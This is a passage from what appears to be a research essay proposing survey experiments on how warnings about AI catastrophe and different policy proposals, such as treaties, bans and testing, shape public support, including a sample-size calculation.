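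That comes from a few people in focus groups, but it would be easy to test. After the same warning, a third of participants could read that the United States should agree on safety rules with its allies. Another third could read that it should sign a treaty with China that lets each country inspect the other's data centres. The rest could read the second version plus an example of a past treaty with a rival under which inspections worked. The treaty with China should better answer the objection about falling behind, but readers may find it less likely to happen. The example is meant to make the treaty seem more achievable.

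Support for a treaty may depend as much on what it forbids as on who signs it. In the University of Maryland survey, a bipartisan majority favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. People can picture such a weapon more easily than a training run above a set amount of computing power. Lundgren and Tallberg also found the clearest preference for international rules on AI in warfare.

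No larger experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have paired a warning about catastrophe with an AI treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is much bigger than the other two, but it compared international rules with national ones and didn't test a treaty or a warning.

### Comparing five policies after the same warning

A researcher could settle much of this by giving everyone the same warning, followed at random by a proposal for licensing, testing, a compute limit, a treaty or a ban, or by neutral filler. If each group were asked only about the policy it read about, the answers would mostly reflect how popular each policy already is. The researcher would also need to ask every group the same questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is without new laws, whether anything can stop it, and whether they would send a letter to a legislator.

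The policies could then rank differently on each question. Testing might leave readers the least fatalistic, because Congress could plausibly require it. Readers shown a ban might perceive the greatest threat, since they may infer that only a grave danger would justify one. A treaty might convince people that a solution exists while making it seem out of reach.

Comparing the policies with each other would take a very large sample. Five policies make ten pairs, and limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent means testing each pair at 0.5 percent. The 1.96 in the sample-size formula then becomes 2.81. To detect a gap between 70 and 75 percent on one yes-or-no question, the calculation is:

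*n* = (2.81 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 2,100 per arm

That is about 12,700 people with the filler arm included. The gaps between policies are likely to be smaller than this calculation assumes, since adding any solution at all may raise support by only one to three points. Detecting a two-point gap would take about 13,700 people per arm. It would be more practical to choose one comparison in advance, such as testing versus a treaty, and treat the other policies as exploratory. Detecting the same gap would then take about 8,100 people per arm.
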